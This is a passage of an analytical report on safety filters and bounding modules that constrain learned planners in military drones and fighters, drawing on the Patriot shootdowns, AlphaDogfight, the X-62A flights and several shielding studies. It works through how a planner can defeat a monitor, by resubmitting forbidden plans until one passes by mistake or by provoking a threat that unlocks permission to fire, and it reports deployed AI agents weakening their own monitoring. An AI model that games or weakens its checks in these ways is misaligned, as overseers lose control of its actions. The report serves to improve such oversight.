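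Accuracy also depended on the viewing angle. It averaged 57 per cent when the radar's downward angle differed by 15 degrees from the nearest angle in training, and 26 per cent when it differed by 45 degrees. The planner's route determines this angle, so the planner affects how accurate the module's information is.

The network also made errors when its reference library showed most vehicles at the test angle but lacked images of a few at that angle. At the 45-degree gap, it recognised those few only 9.0 per cent of the time, and usually gave them the name of a vehicle it had seen at that angle. When the library had no vehicles at that angle, the recognition rate was 22.4 per cent. If the same thing happened with a military library, an ambulance missing at one angle might be labelled as a troop carrier the network had seen at that angle.

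These figures are not error rates for a weapon. Naming one of 40 similar vehicles is harder than telling a tank from a taxi, and mistaking one lorry for another may not matter legally. But the tests were also easier than combat, because each image contained one vehicle that somebody had already located. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) adds that bad weather, smoke, camouflage and partly hidden vehicles may all reduce accuracy, and that military image sets tend to be poorer and to cover fewer environments than civilian ones.

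### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Wrong facts can make a correct rule fail even in a system with no learned components. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. Patriot classified objects using criteria that people had programmed. Its main task was to stop ballistic missiles, but its crews could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

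On 22 March a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. According to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the RAF inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world. The Tornado's descent fitted these criteria, and the symbol on the Patriot crew's screen showed a missile coming straight at them.

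The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire and few ways to identify the aircraft. They sent it an electronic "friend or foe" query and got no reply, because the Tornado's transponder had a fault that the Tornado's crew didn't know about. The Patriot crew couldn't try a second, unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used, because nobody had loaded the codes. Their battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They fired on the Tornado and killed both airmen.

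The RAF inquiry found that the crew had complied with their rules of engagement. US Central Command reached the same conclusion, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). A bounding module that enforced those rules on the same data would have approved the shot. The inquiry faulted the rules as not robust enough to protect a misclassified friendly aircraft. It also found that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited for its flight path to change.

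The second aircraft was a US Navy F/A-18, shot down on 2 April. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes how one battery mistook it for an Iraqi missile and alerted a command centre. The command centre and then a second battery made the same mistake. The matching reports made all three crews "increasingly confident", and the centre ordered the launch of two missiles, which killed the pilot. The published summary doesn't explain why they all misread the track. But if the three reports had a common cause, the second and third added much less evidence than the crews thought.

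Such errors were likely because coalition flights far outnumbered enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles amid some 41,000 coalition flights. Two mistaken shootdowns in 41,000 flights is an error rate of about one in 20,000. But Hawley (2007) points out in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that US Patriot units made only 11 engagements in all, so the two that hit friendly aircraft were 18 per cent of the total.

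A person could have stopped each launch, but that gave little protection. The Board found that Patriot's procedures were largely automatic and that the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. Hawley, who studied the incidents for the Army Research Laboratory, reports that earlier tests had revealed the misclassification problem, but the crews' training never included the warning. The Board recommended giving operators more control, better identification equipment and a shared picture of the airspace. The added control would do little without the other two, because an operator who has only the system's label can't check it.

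The causes of more recent misidentifications are less clear. CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* reports a preliminary finding that another US aircraft shot down the F-16 on 4 December 2026. Three US jets were also shot down by mistake over Kuwait in March. The report does not cover how the identifications failed or whether automation played a part.

### When the planner and the module share a classifier

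On a small drone, the planner and the module will often share a camera and a classifier, because a second pair would add weight and draw power, and developers may have only one set of suitable images for training. If the classifier gives a wrong label, both the planner and the module rely on it, so the module guards only against a planner that ignores the label.

Suppose each of two classifiers mislabels 5 per cent of civilian vehicles as targets. If their errors were independent, both would mislabel the same vehicle only 0.25 per cent of the time (0.05 × 0.05). But suppose smoke or an unusual paint scheme causes both classifiers to mislabel 1 per cent of civilian vehicles, and each independently mislabels 4 per cent of the rest. Each is still wrong about 5 per cent of the time, but both now mislabel the same vehicle about 1.2 per cent of the time, nearly five times as often. With one shared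 classifier, every error is shared, so the figure is 5 per cent.

Independence therefore requires a different kind of sensor, such as a thermal sensor or radar, which would fail under different conditions from the camera, and a classifier trained on separate data. The extra equipment takes up room that could hold fuel or a weapon, and a radar's transmissions can reveal the aircraft's position. Requiring both classifiers to agree also blocks more lawful attacks. If each recognises 95 per cent of lawful targets and their misses are independent, only about 90 per cent of lawful targets will be recognised by both.

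An enemy who tries to mislead the sensors makes these calculations less reliable, because an error rate measured on ordinary vehicles does little to predict the error rate on disguised ones. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) lists stable performance under jamming and deliberate interference as a goal for recognition systems. A module can at least treat missing or contradictory data as a reason to refuse. Patriot's logic instead treated the Tornado's missing reply as evidence that the aircraft was hostile.

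### Acting on beliefs instead of facts

For measured quantities such as position, designers can add a margin. Suppose an aircraft must stay at least 5 km from a border, its navigation may be wrong by 200 metres, and its position data may be two seconds old. At 250 metres per second, it could have moved 500 metres in that time, so the module should turn it back at 5.7 km. Designers can't add a comparable margin to a label such as "ambulance" or "troop carrier", because there is no measurable distance between the two categories.

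Alternatively, software can keep a list of every situation that fits the observations so far. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) built shields that allow an action only if it is safe in every situation on the list and leaves a safe way to continue. After each action and observation, the software adds whatever could have happened next and removes whatever the observation rules out. This method doesn't require probabilities, but the software's model must include everything that can happen.

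Carr and colleagues tested the method on six small simulated tasks. In one, an agent with limited vision has to reach a door while a faster robot moves about. At one point the shield blocked two directions, so the agent scanned the whole area instead, which shortened the list of places where the robot could be. Averaged over the six tasks, agents without a shield broke the safety rule in 3,153 of 5,000 training episodes, while agents with a shield never broke it.

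This method could be too strict to use for a weapon. Almost any classifier will occasionally mistake an ambulance for a troop carrier, so "ambulance" might never leave the list, and the shield would then never permit an attack. The number of possible lists can also become unmanageable. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) notes that this number grows exponentially with the number of ambiguous observations, and it divides the problem among smaller shields to keep the computation practical.

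A less strict shield can use probabilities. In *Rule-based Shielding for Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning* (Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli, 2021), an expert writes a rule such as "move fast if the path is probably clear", and software sets the exact threshold, for instance 93.4 per cent, by analysing the planner's past decisions. This is reasonable for a robot's speed, but a commander should set the threshold for an attack, because otherwise the limit would be based on the past decisions of the planner it is supposed to restrain.

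The classifier can also give several possible answers instead of one. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) use conformal prediction, which chooses a set of answers large enough to include the true one with a stated probability, such as 95 per cent. The shield allows only actions that are safe for every answer in the set. They tested it in simulation with a small robot that stood in for an aircraft following the centre line of a taxiway. Raising the required probability to 99.5 per cent reduced failures, but the sets grew, and the robot more often had no permitted action.

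The stated probability holds only if the images in operation resemble those used for calibration. The shield can make them differ, because it changes where the robot goes and therefore what it sees. Scarbro and colleagues leave a guarantee for the whole system to future work. Small risks also add up over a mission. Even for a robot that perceives everything correctly, they prove only that the risk over n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ, if each permitted action carries a risk of at most λ and the robot never gets stuck. With λ at 0.001, the risk over 30 steps could be as high as 3 per cent.

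Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, also allow for the fact that testers know the classifier's error rates only roughly. Their shield calculates a range for each error rate from the test data. It then keeps a set B of all the beliefs that fit those ranges and the observations so far, where a belief b assigns a probability b(s) to each possible situation s. It permits an action a only if

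the minimum over all b in B of Σ b(s) · ok(s, a) ≥ β.

Here ok(s, a) is 1 if an ordinary shield would allow action a in situation s and 0 otherwise, and β is the required certainty. The sum is the probability that the action is acceptable, which the shield calculates using the most pessimistic belief.

Suppose testers show a classifier 200 lawful targets and 200 other vehicles, and it labels 190 of each correctly. The 95 per cent confidence intervals are about 91.0 to 97.6 per cent for the share of targets it labels "target", and 2.4 to 9.0 per cent for the share of other vehicles it labels "target". If 1 vehicle in 50 is a target, the chance that a "target" label is right could be between about 17 and 45 per cent. The shield would use the lower figure and block firing unless further observations raised it.

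This approach suits learned planners because the measured ranges can stay in use after a planner is retrained. Retraining may send the drone to different places, but it doesn't change how often the classifier mistakes a given kind of vehicle seen under given conditions. On four simulated tasks, Scarbro and Mangal's shield and its variants improved safety over earlier methods, but the version with a proven guarantee was too slow for the largest models, and the faster version lacks that guarantee. Scarbro and Mangal also assume that designers know exactly how the situation can change from one step to the next, which is easier to know for a taxiing aircraft than for a battle. If smoke or a disguise pushes the classifier's true error rate outside the measured range, the guarantee no longer applies, but the shield's calculations will look the same.

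## Does the guarantee hold when the planner's aims are unknown?

Suppose the sensors are accurate and the module knows every fact that its rules mention. The planner's aims may still be opaque, because nobody can read from its parameters what it is pursuing. For a limit that somebody has specified, this makes no difference to the proof. Let S be the set of traces that respect the limit, and let C stand for everything the module relies on, such as an accurate model of the aircraft, correct data and a fallback action that works. The guarantee is then

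for every planner π: if C holds, the trace that π and the module produce together is in S.

The guarantee holds whatever the planner's aims are, but it covers only S. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) defines safety as "not violating any specified constraints". The planner can still choose any permitted action, and some of those actions may cause harm that no constraint covers.

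The guarantee also no longer holds when C fails, and C depends more on the planner than the formula implies. The planner's route determines the angle from which the classifier views a vehicle, and its manoeuvres can take the aircraft into conditions where the model is inaccurate. The module must also remain intact, and ABC News reported in October 2026 that deployed AI agents had weakened their own monitoring.

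### Freedom inside the limits

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, call a safety filter perfect if it has two properties. Write φ(s, a) for the action the filter sends when the planner proposes action a in situation s. Then

φ(s, a) is safe for every proposed a, and φ(s, a) = a whenever a is already safe.

The second property is minimal interference, which shields also aim for. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a planner behind a perfect filter can eventually perform as well as one trained with the limits in mind. Such a filter need not make the planner less capable in the long run, but it also does not stop the planner from pursuing a bad aim in ways that cross no limit.

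In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) give a small example in which a simulated vehicle moves along a line and must stay between −1 and 1. Its reward is highest at −2 and 2, which are both out of bounds. It scores −2 per step in the middle of the line and −1 at either limit. They trained a planner on this reward alone, behind a filter. The planner drove as close to the limit as it could and braked just in time, and the filter kept the vehicle inside on every test run that began where braking could still work.

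An aircraft whose planner had learned to value something across a border might likewise spend its mission flying along the geofence. The limit would hold, but air-defence crews on the other side might think an attack was coming.

### Head-on attacks in AlphaDogfight

A planner can also do something dangerous because nobody wrote a rule against it. In August 2020, eight teams entered AI pilots in the final of AlphaDogfight, a simulated dogfighting contest that DARPA sponsored. Heron Systems won, and its AI pilot then beat an experienced human F-16 pilot five fights to none.

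DeMay, White and colleagues, who helped run the contest, attribute Heron's success to aggressive and very accurate forward gun attacks (*AlphaDogfight Trials*, 2022). According to the Center for Public Integrity, Heron's pilot turned straight at its opponent, fired, and veered away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. Air Force and Navy training rules normally forbid pilots to come within 500 feet of each other or to attack head-on. The distance prevents accidents and keeps pilots from flying through the wreckage of aircraft they have just destroyed.

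The simulation had no such rule for Heron's pilot to break. A filter working as specified would have let it pass at 100 feet if the filter prevented only collisions, but would have turned it away if the filter enforced a 500-foot separation. DeMay and colleagues warn that adding extra rewards to speed up training may encourage unintended behaviour, though they don't attribute Heron's tactic to such rewards.

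The contest is limited evidence about real combat because the AI pilots had perfect information about both aircraft, which no real sensor provides. In DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), the programme manager, Colonel Dan Javorsek, describes the victory as one "in this limited environment".

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that later simulations lacked a different rule, one against overloading the aircraft's structure, and that the developers added it before the AI flew a real jet. In both cases, human practice already included the missing rule. But a learned planner might find a tactic that no pilot has tried, and nobody would have written a rule about it.

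### An approach that leads to permission to fire

Some rules depend on the enemy's actions, which the planner can influence. For example, an uncrewed fighter is on patrol with orders to fire only in self-defence. In training, its planner earned 100 points for destroying an opponent and lost 200 for being shot down. The aircraft now detects a foreign fighter 40 km away.

If the planner keeps its distance, nothing happens and it scores zero. If it closes to 5 km, suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that the other pilot feels threatened and prepares to fire. An attack is then imminent, so the self-defence rule permits force. If the planner wins nine such fights in ten, the expected value of approaching is

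0.3 × (0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 200) = 21.

The planner therefore approaches, which leads to a fight the commander wanted to avoid. The module finds no violation at any stage, because the airspace is open, no rule sets a minimum distance, and an attack really is imminent by the time the planner requests permission to fire.

The planner need not represent provocation as a goal. Training may have made approaches more likely because reward often followed them. The planner could also be approaching to comply with the positive-identification rule in the sample rules of engagement, which requires visual identification and so sometimes requires flying close. Planners with different aims could produce the same trace, and the module couldn't distinguish them because it has no other evidence. Commanders have a similar problem with an aggressive pilot, but they can question the pilot afterwards.

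Learned policies can discover moves that depend on an opponent's reaction. Wu and colleagues trained four-legged robots to play a touchdown game on a field of 5.2 by 3 metres. One robot learned to feint past a human defender, which works only if the defender responds to the false move. In the same game, a player wins at once if its opponent breaks a safety limit, and the simulator assigns fault for a collision to whichever robot was closing faster. Such rules reward a player for getting its opponent to commit the fault. Wu and colleagues describe feints and sudden turns, but not deliberate provocation, so the experiment shows only that training can produce the skill that provocation would require.

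A rule-writer who foresees the problem can deal with it. The module could require a commander's approval before the aircraft comes within 10 km of a foreign one, a condition it can check from the trace. Alternatively, the rules could withdraw the self-defence exception after an unapproved approach. The aircraft would then be unable to defend itself after an innocent mistake, but a government might accept this because nobody is aboard.

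The designers could also change the reward so that destroying an opponent in self-defence earned nothing. The value of approaching would then be 0.3 × (0.9 × 0 − 0.1 × 200) = −6, so the planner would score higher by staying away. It would still have an incentive to fight if attacked, because it would still lose 200 points if shot down. All these remedies work only if somebody notices this route to a permitted attack beforehand, and any list of prohibitions has the same difficulty.

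### Two hundred forbidden plans

The planner can also affect how often the module's own errors matter. Suppose a module that relies on a classifier wrongly passes 1 per cent of forbidden plans. A planner that submits one forbidden plan has a 1 per cent chance of getting it through. If it submits 200 and the module's errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87.

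The chance that the module has wrongly approved at least one forbidden plan first exceeds one half at the 69th plan. To keep that chance below 5 per cent over 200 plans, the module could wrongly approve only about one forbidden plan in 3,900.

A planner could submit 200 plans by replanning each time the module refuses one. At one plan a second, this would take less than three and a half minutes. The planner stops when the module accepts a plan, so the plan it carries out may be one the module accepted by mistake. This would rarely happen if the planner gave up after its first refusal, but most planners would be much less capable without replanning.

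The figure of 87 per cent depends heavily on independence, which can fail in either direction.

| How the module's errors are related | Chance that at least one of 200 forbidden plans passes |
|---|---|
| All 200 plans are effectively the same and get the same answer | 1% |
| Ten groups of 20 similar plans, with one answer for each group | 10% |
| Every error is independent | 87% |
| Independent, but the error rate rises to 5% for the last 100 plans | 99.8% |

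If a module's software and data don't change, it gives the same answer to the same plan every time, so the planner gains nothing by resubmitting a refused plan. The true risk is therefore lower than 87 per cent for a planner that keeps proposing small variations on one idea.

The risk is higher if the planner adjusts to refusals. The 1 per cent that testers measured on a random sample of forbidden plans then doesn't apply to its later plans, because they are no longer a random sample. Even without any intent to deceive, a search that discards refused plans and keeps looking will tend to move towards plans the module accepts, including forbidden plans it accepts by mistake.

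Weather can have a similar effect. Suppose the module wrongly passes 0.1 per cent of forbidden plans on clear days and 10 per cent in smoke, and one mission in 11 takes place in smoke. The average is still 1 per cent, but over 200 forbidden plans the chance of at least one false pass is about 18 per cent on a clear day and almost 100 per cent in smoke.

A simple counter that switches the module to the fallback action after five refusals cuts the chance that a forbidden plan gets through on one mission to about 5 per cent (1 − 0.99⁵). But over 40 such missions the planner could again submit 200 forbidden plans, so someone should examine the refusals between missions.

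This calculation doesn't apply to exact rules, which have no 1 per cent error rate. A geofence will block the 200th attempt to cross just as it blocked the first, as long as its model and position data are accurate.

### Planners that learn to depend on the filter

If an aircraft's filter fails or someone switches it off, whether the aircraft behaves well depends partly on how its planner learned. Nathaniel Hamilton (not the colonel in the drone story) and colleagues trained 880 agents on three simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, docking a spacecraft in two dimensions, and docking one in three.

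In the docking tasks, the agent starts 100 to 150 metres from another spacecraft. It must come within 20 metres while moving at less than 0.2 metres per second. The filter enforces a speed limit that tightens on the way in:

v ≤ 0.2 + 0.00205d,

where d is the distance in metres and v the speed in metres per second. At 100 metres, the limit is about 0.41 metres per second.

Hamilton and colleagues trained some agents with a filter that corrected them without penalty, and others with a small loss of reward each time the filter intervened. They then tested the agents with the filter on and off. They used switching filters that determined the safe set either from a stored formula or by simulating a backup manoeuvre.

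| Task and filter | Penalty for interventions | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2D docking, simulated backup | no | 92% | 34% |
| 2D docking, simulated backup | yes | 73% | 46% |
| 3D docking, simulated backup | no | 50% | 44% |
| 3D docking, simulated backup | yes | 89% | 92% |
| 2D docking, stored formula | no | 85% | 83% |
| 2D docking, stored formula | yes | 88% | 89% |

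Hamilton and colleagues conclude that agents "sometimes" learn to depend on the filter. A penalty made this less likely but did not rule it out. Agents with identical settings also differed according to the random numbers that started their training, so a developer has to test the particular agent that will fly.

Agents can also depend on the filter without their success rates showing it. With a stored formula and no penalty, the agents docked almost as often without the filter as with it. But the filter had been correcting them on an average of 242 of the 349 steps in a docking, and without it they broke a speed limit on 155 of 230 steps. For agents trained with the penalty, the rates of corrections and violations were each only about one in 600 steps.

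Agents trained with neither a filter nor a penalty also broke the limits on about half their steps, so the filter hadn't caused these agents' speeding. Training with the filter but no penalty gave them no reason to slow down by themselves.

The figure of 242 also makes 200 forbidden plans more plausible, since these agents proposed more than 200 blocked commands in one docking without any hostile aim. The speed limit is an exact rule, so those commands didn't each have a 1 per cent chance of getting through. A classifier-based module under a similar load would have many chances to make a mistake.

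Some developers may prefer not to penalise interventions, because training with the filter can make a planner more capable. In simulation, Wu and colleagues compared robots trained with a filter against robots that got the same filter only at deployment. When two robots raced for each other's line, adding the filter at deployment raised the share of games without a safety violation by up to 22.4 percentage points and hardly changed how often the robots won. In a version with an attacker and a defender, one type of robot won 68 per cent of its games without the filter and 46 per cent with it. Wu and colleagues attribute this drop to the filter repeatedly interrupting the robots, which kept proposing unsafe actions.

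Wu and colleagues' own robots trained and played with the same filter and won 76.5 per cent of their games in the race. That is a good reason to train with the filter, but the researchers give no results for these robots with the filter off, so a developer who follows their advice would still need Hamilton and colleagues' test.

Two more 2026 studies found that training with the module helped. When Zhang and colleagues stopped training the planner through the filter in a driving task, its average score fell from 19.2 to 9.0 and its safety rate from 100 to 98.4 per cent. In *Learning When to Act*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) trained controllers to decide how long they could safely wait between commands. Controllers trained without the module had waits shorter by a factor of 1.27 to 1.84, and they let two of the three test systems stray much further from their targets.

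These studies also show that the formal guarantee can easily be lost while the module appears to work. Haroon and colleagues verified their certificate for three simulated systems, but it failed for the fourth, a quadcopter with 12 state variables, because small deviations could grow by about 19 per cent with each backup command. The trained controller never triggered the module in their main tests, even when they changed the quadcopter's mass by 30 per cent. They describe this record as a property of the trained controller under the tested conditions, not a formal guarantee.

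Developers lose the proof for a different reason when the filter is learned. Wu and colleagues' filter is a neural network that approximates the perfect one, and their robots broke a safety limit in about one game in ten. Zhang and colleagues did much better with a simulated humanoid robot that had to walk without entering areas reserved for people. It stayed out in 99.95 per cent of 4,096 trials, failing about twice, but they say that their controller has no formal guarantee. When a learned filter controls a learned planner, nobody can fully read either network.

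Zhang and colleagues also consider situations where no safe action exists. When somebody pushes their robot too hard for it to keep both its balance and its distance from a protected area, the filter selects the action with the lowest predicted harm, and the robot falls away from the area. For an aircraft module, someone would have to decide in advance which harm counts as lowest.

### Dogfights on the X-62A

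The X-62A programme provides the best public evidence on learned planners behind a module in real flight. TWZ's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* reports that machine-learning agents flew the X-62A, the modified F-16 that later carried Guardrails, on 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. The aircraft then flew dogfights against a crewed F-16, progressing from defensive manoeuvres to attacks and then to nose-to-nose passes. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, which would have put them just over a second from collision if that was their closing speed.

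The Air Current describes a system of "safety trips" that protected the aircraft while the agents flew it. The system monitors more than 200 limits and dates from the late 1990s, long before anyone put a learned planner in the aircraft. When the jet approaches a limit, a trip disconnects the experimental controller, steadies the aircraft and hands it to a safety pilot. Bill Gray, the chief test pilot at the Air Force Test Pilot School, calls the agents "completely unproven robots", but says every test was no riskier than normal F-16 flying, because the trips protect the aircraft so well. This is the bounding school's argument in practice, since the engineers left the trips unchanged and did not have to understand the agents.

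In a DARPA video quoted by TWZ, an official said the agents never violated the training rules, which set safety and ethical norms for pilots. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the safety pilots never had to take control from the AI during the flights before the dogfights.

This record shows that learned agents, automatic limits and a safety pilot can together fly close combat manoeuvres without a reported breach. The published accounts don't report how often the trips activated, so outsiders can't tell whether the agents stayed within the limits by themselves. Twenty-one flights without a takeover also can't rule out a true takeover rate as high as 13 per cent, which would produce such a run about 5 per cent of the time (0.87²¹ ≈ 0.05). That calculation assumes the system stayed the same, but engineers reprogrammed the agents almost daily and changed more than 100,000 lines of code.

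The developers also knew the training rules in advance and could prepare the agents for them, so the flights did not test for harms that nobody had specified. The agents had no weapons to release at a real enemy, and nobody deliberately trained one to work against the limits. Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* reports that officials withheld the win–loss record for national security reasons. An agent that flew cautiously and lost every fight could have followed the rules equally well. The trips also handed control of the jet to a person in the cockpit, and an uncrewed fighter has nobody aboard to take over.

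Testing has since become more realistic. In *AF Secretary Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards*, Hatch and Kozaitis describe a flight on 2 May 2024 with Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, in the front seat. Army Recognition reports that a Lockheed Martin agent flew the jet through missile-evasion manoeuvres in a project called Have Remy.

In April 2026 the Test Pilot School ran two programmes at once. In the first, Have Heat, an agent used live data from an infrared sensor to steer the X-62A towards another aircraft. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts of a real T-38 jet over eight flights. The agent had to rely on sensor data about its target, unlike the AlphaDogfight agents, which had perfect information.

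The second programme, Have Holidays, is closer to the problem of unknown aims. Kohler reports in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* that the school put an outside supplier's agent on the jet and tested improved safety rules that keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by the user. An armed force that buys planners from several companies will often know little about how each planner learned, so it needs limits that work for all of them. Kohler gives no figures on how often the rules intervened and doesn't say whether any agent tried to exceed the limits.

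### What testing and interpretability could add

The guarantee already covers every planner, so learning more about one planner cannot extend it. That knowledge could still help developers estimate what the planner will do within the limits and how often it will attempt actions that the module must block.

One useful method is to change a single condition and see whether the planner behaves differently. Hamilton and colleagues did this by switching the filter off. In the earlier example, engineers could simulate the same 100 encounters twice, once with permission to fire in self-defence and once without any permission to fire. If the planner flew close in 40 encounters with the permission and in 10 without it, most of its approaches would depend on the prospect of firing rather than the need to identify the other aircraft. This works only if the planner receives the current rules as an input.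 Otherwise, they would have to train a second planner without the permission and compare the two.

The module's record of refusals is another source of evidence. A planner that needs correction at most steps is relying on the module, and a sudden rise in refusals after retraining would be a warning. But the planner in the self-defence example proposes nothing forbidden, so its record would show no refusals.

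Interpretability research, which tries to explain a network's outputs by examining its internal calculations, could help with such a planner. Many reinforcement-learning methods train a second network alongside the policy to estimate how much reward will follow from each situation. In the example, an accurate estimate would be 21 when the other aircraft is distant and peaceful and the planner will go on to approach it, and 70 when that aircraft is about to attack. An engineer who found that the estimate rose when the other pilot became hostile would know that the planner had an incentive to provoke, without interpreting the whole policy.

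Such a check is only as reliable as the estimate, which may be wrong in situations unlike those in training. It also covers only what someone has thought to test for. Colonel James Valpiani, who commanded the Test Pilot School during the dogfights, says in the DARPA video that machine-learning agents are "not fully understandable". In 2024 he told reporters that no civil or military process existed for certifying such agents to control an aircraft.

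A planner built on a language model may have no comparable estimate to inspect. It can explain its plan, but the explanation is a product of the same training and may leave out what determined the choice. Engineers can test the explanation by changing the circumstance it cites and checking whether the plan changes. If the planner's stated reason for approaching an aircraft is to identify it, but it still approaches when the identity is already known, identification was not the reason.

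## What a refusal costs and who may change the limits

When a bounding module refuses an action in combat, every fallback may put somebody in danger, so even a correct refusal can lead to deaths. Commanders therefore have a reason to loosen the limits, and training a planner to win can favor plans that get around them.

### When no fallback is safe

Suppose an armed drone is escorting a medical helicopter and its camera picks up a truck that may carry a missile launcher. The planner proposes to fire, but the module refuses because the classifier's confidence is 0.90 and the rule requires 0.95. If the drone holds fire and the truck is a launcher, its crew may shoot down the helicopter. If the drone turns away, the helicopter loses its escort. The module could refer the decision to an operator, but a missile flying at 600 metres per second covers 3 km in five seconds, which is barely enough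 time for the operator to look at the image.

Guardrails' backup turn works well for keeping an aircraft out of forbidden airspace, but it can also make the aircraft easier to hit with a missile. At 200 metres per second and 60 degrees of bank, the turn takes about 37 seconds, and an enemy can predict the path.

Arkin's argument that a robot can hold fire because it need not protect itself works best for a drone on its own. If the drone waits too long, its owner loses a machine. The escort's refusal to fire puts the helicopter's crew and patients at risk, and they have not agreed to accept that risk.

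Sometimes the module can avoid the dilemma by refusing earlier. It could block any route through the range of a known launcher unless an operator is on the link and ready to decide. The refusal then results in a detour. The same reasoning underlies the safe set, which requires the car to brake well before the wall. Refusing earlier helps only with threats that are already on the map.

If the link fails, the aircraft can also carry on with its last approved plan. *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (Ramos Silva and Burke, 2026) reports tests in which a 37.8-minute drone mission continued through a four-minute loss of contact with the program commanding it. That suits a survey flight, but an armed drone that carried on would be attacking on old information, so its limits on time, area and number of attacks would have to be set tightly before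 takeoff.

### False passes and false blocks

Since a stricter module trades false passes for false blocks, the best setting depends on how bad each error is.

The table compares three invented settings of the same module on the earlier example of 1,000 proposed attacks, of which 50 are forbidden. The last three columns give the total harm from errors, counting each false block as 1 and each false pass as 5, 20 or 500.

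| Setting | False passes | False blocks | Cost at 5 to 1 | Cost at 20 to 1 | Cost at 500 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient (passes 10% of forbidden attacks, blocks 1% of permitted ones) | 5 | 9.5 | **34.5** | 109.5 | 2,509.5 |
| Middle (2% and 5%) | 1 | 47.5 | 52.5 | **67.5** | 547.5 |
| Strict (0.4% and 20%) | 0.2 | 190 | 191 | 194 | **290** |

The middle setting is best if a false pass is between about 10 and 178 times as bad as a false block. Below that range the lenient setting is better, and above it the strict one is.

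The same reasoning gives a threshold for a single decision. Let R be the cost of a false pass divided by the cost of a false block, and let c be the probability that the attack is permitted. Firing has the lower expected cost if (1 − c)R < c, which means

c > R / (R + 1).

The threshold of 0.95 in the basic attack rule therefore implies that a false pass is 19 times as bad as a false block. That threshold may be far too low for a drone hunting parked lorries, because the drone can come back tomorrow. It may be too high for the escort drone, since a false block could mean losing the helicopter. If a commander judged that loss to be a third as bad as hitting an innocent truck, R would be 3, and the drone could fire at 0.75.

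However, a commander can't set R freely. The Additional Protocol requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, so giving false blocks a heavy weight does not by itself make a doubtful attack lawful. The harm an error would cause also changes during a mission, so one threshold cannot suit both the flight out, when the escort protects an empty helicopter, and the flight back, when there are patients aboard. Somebody has to change the threshold, or approve in advance the conditions under which it changes.

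### Refusals in simulated evacuation and supply missions

The October 2026 study by Kekatos and colleagues, whose module caught the medical flight carrying ammunition, provides the most complete measurements of the downsides of refusals. The study was done entirely in simulation.

One of the two planners arranges medical evacuations, and the other routes supply convoys, books border crossings and shares manifests with allies and contractors. The module applies rules about place, time and text to one record of events. A landing zone must lie outside a threat's range unless terrain hides the zone. An urgent casualty must leave within an hour of the report, and a unit may release a patient's record only after somebody has authorised the release for that patient and that recipient. The module also looks for words in a cargo manifest that contradict the official cargo field.

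For each planner, the team wrote nine sequences that lead to a violation and nine legitimate ones. The results were identical for both planners because the team had copied the supply cases from the medical ones.

| Checks in use | Violating sequences that succeeded | Legitimate sequences refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% |
| Place, time or text alone | 78% | 0% |
| Best pair (place and text) | 33% | 0% |
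| All three, with doubtful cases sent to an operator | 11% | 0% |
| All three, with doubtful cases refused | 0% | 0% |
| Each request checked without its history | 67% | 33% |

The simple filter in the last row missed two-thirds of the violations and also refused a third of the legitimate work, because it had no memory and couldn't tell whether anyone had authorised a release earlier.

Nine cases are too few to establish a rate, so the team generated 400 more for each planner from the same patterns. The full module missed no violations and refused no legitimate requests, which puts the true rate of each error below about 2 per cent for cases of this type. The generated cases had first exposed a fault that the hand-written cases had not revealed. Two parts of the module looked up the same authorisation under different names, so it refused all 33 legitimate requests to open a data feed.

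To find out what happens after a refusal, the team ran 400 evacuation missions with a scripted planner that tried to minimise the casualty's travel time and had no information about the rules on releasing records. Without the module, the planner broke a rule in 77 per cent of missions and always completed its delivery. With the module, it broke no rules and completed its delivery in 85 per cent of missions.

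The module refused something in 308 missions. In 80.5 per cent of those, the planner recovered by choosing another facility or obtaining the missing authorisation, which typically took two extra requests and one more round of planning. It abandoned the other 60, in which no permitted facility was within reach.

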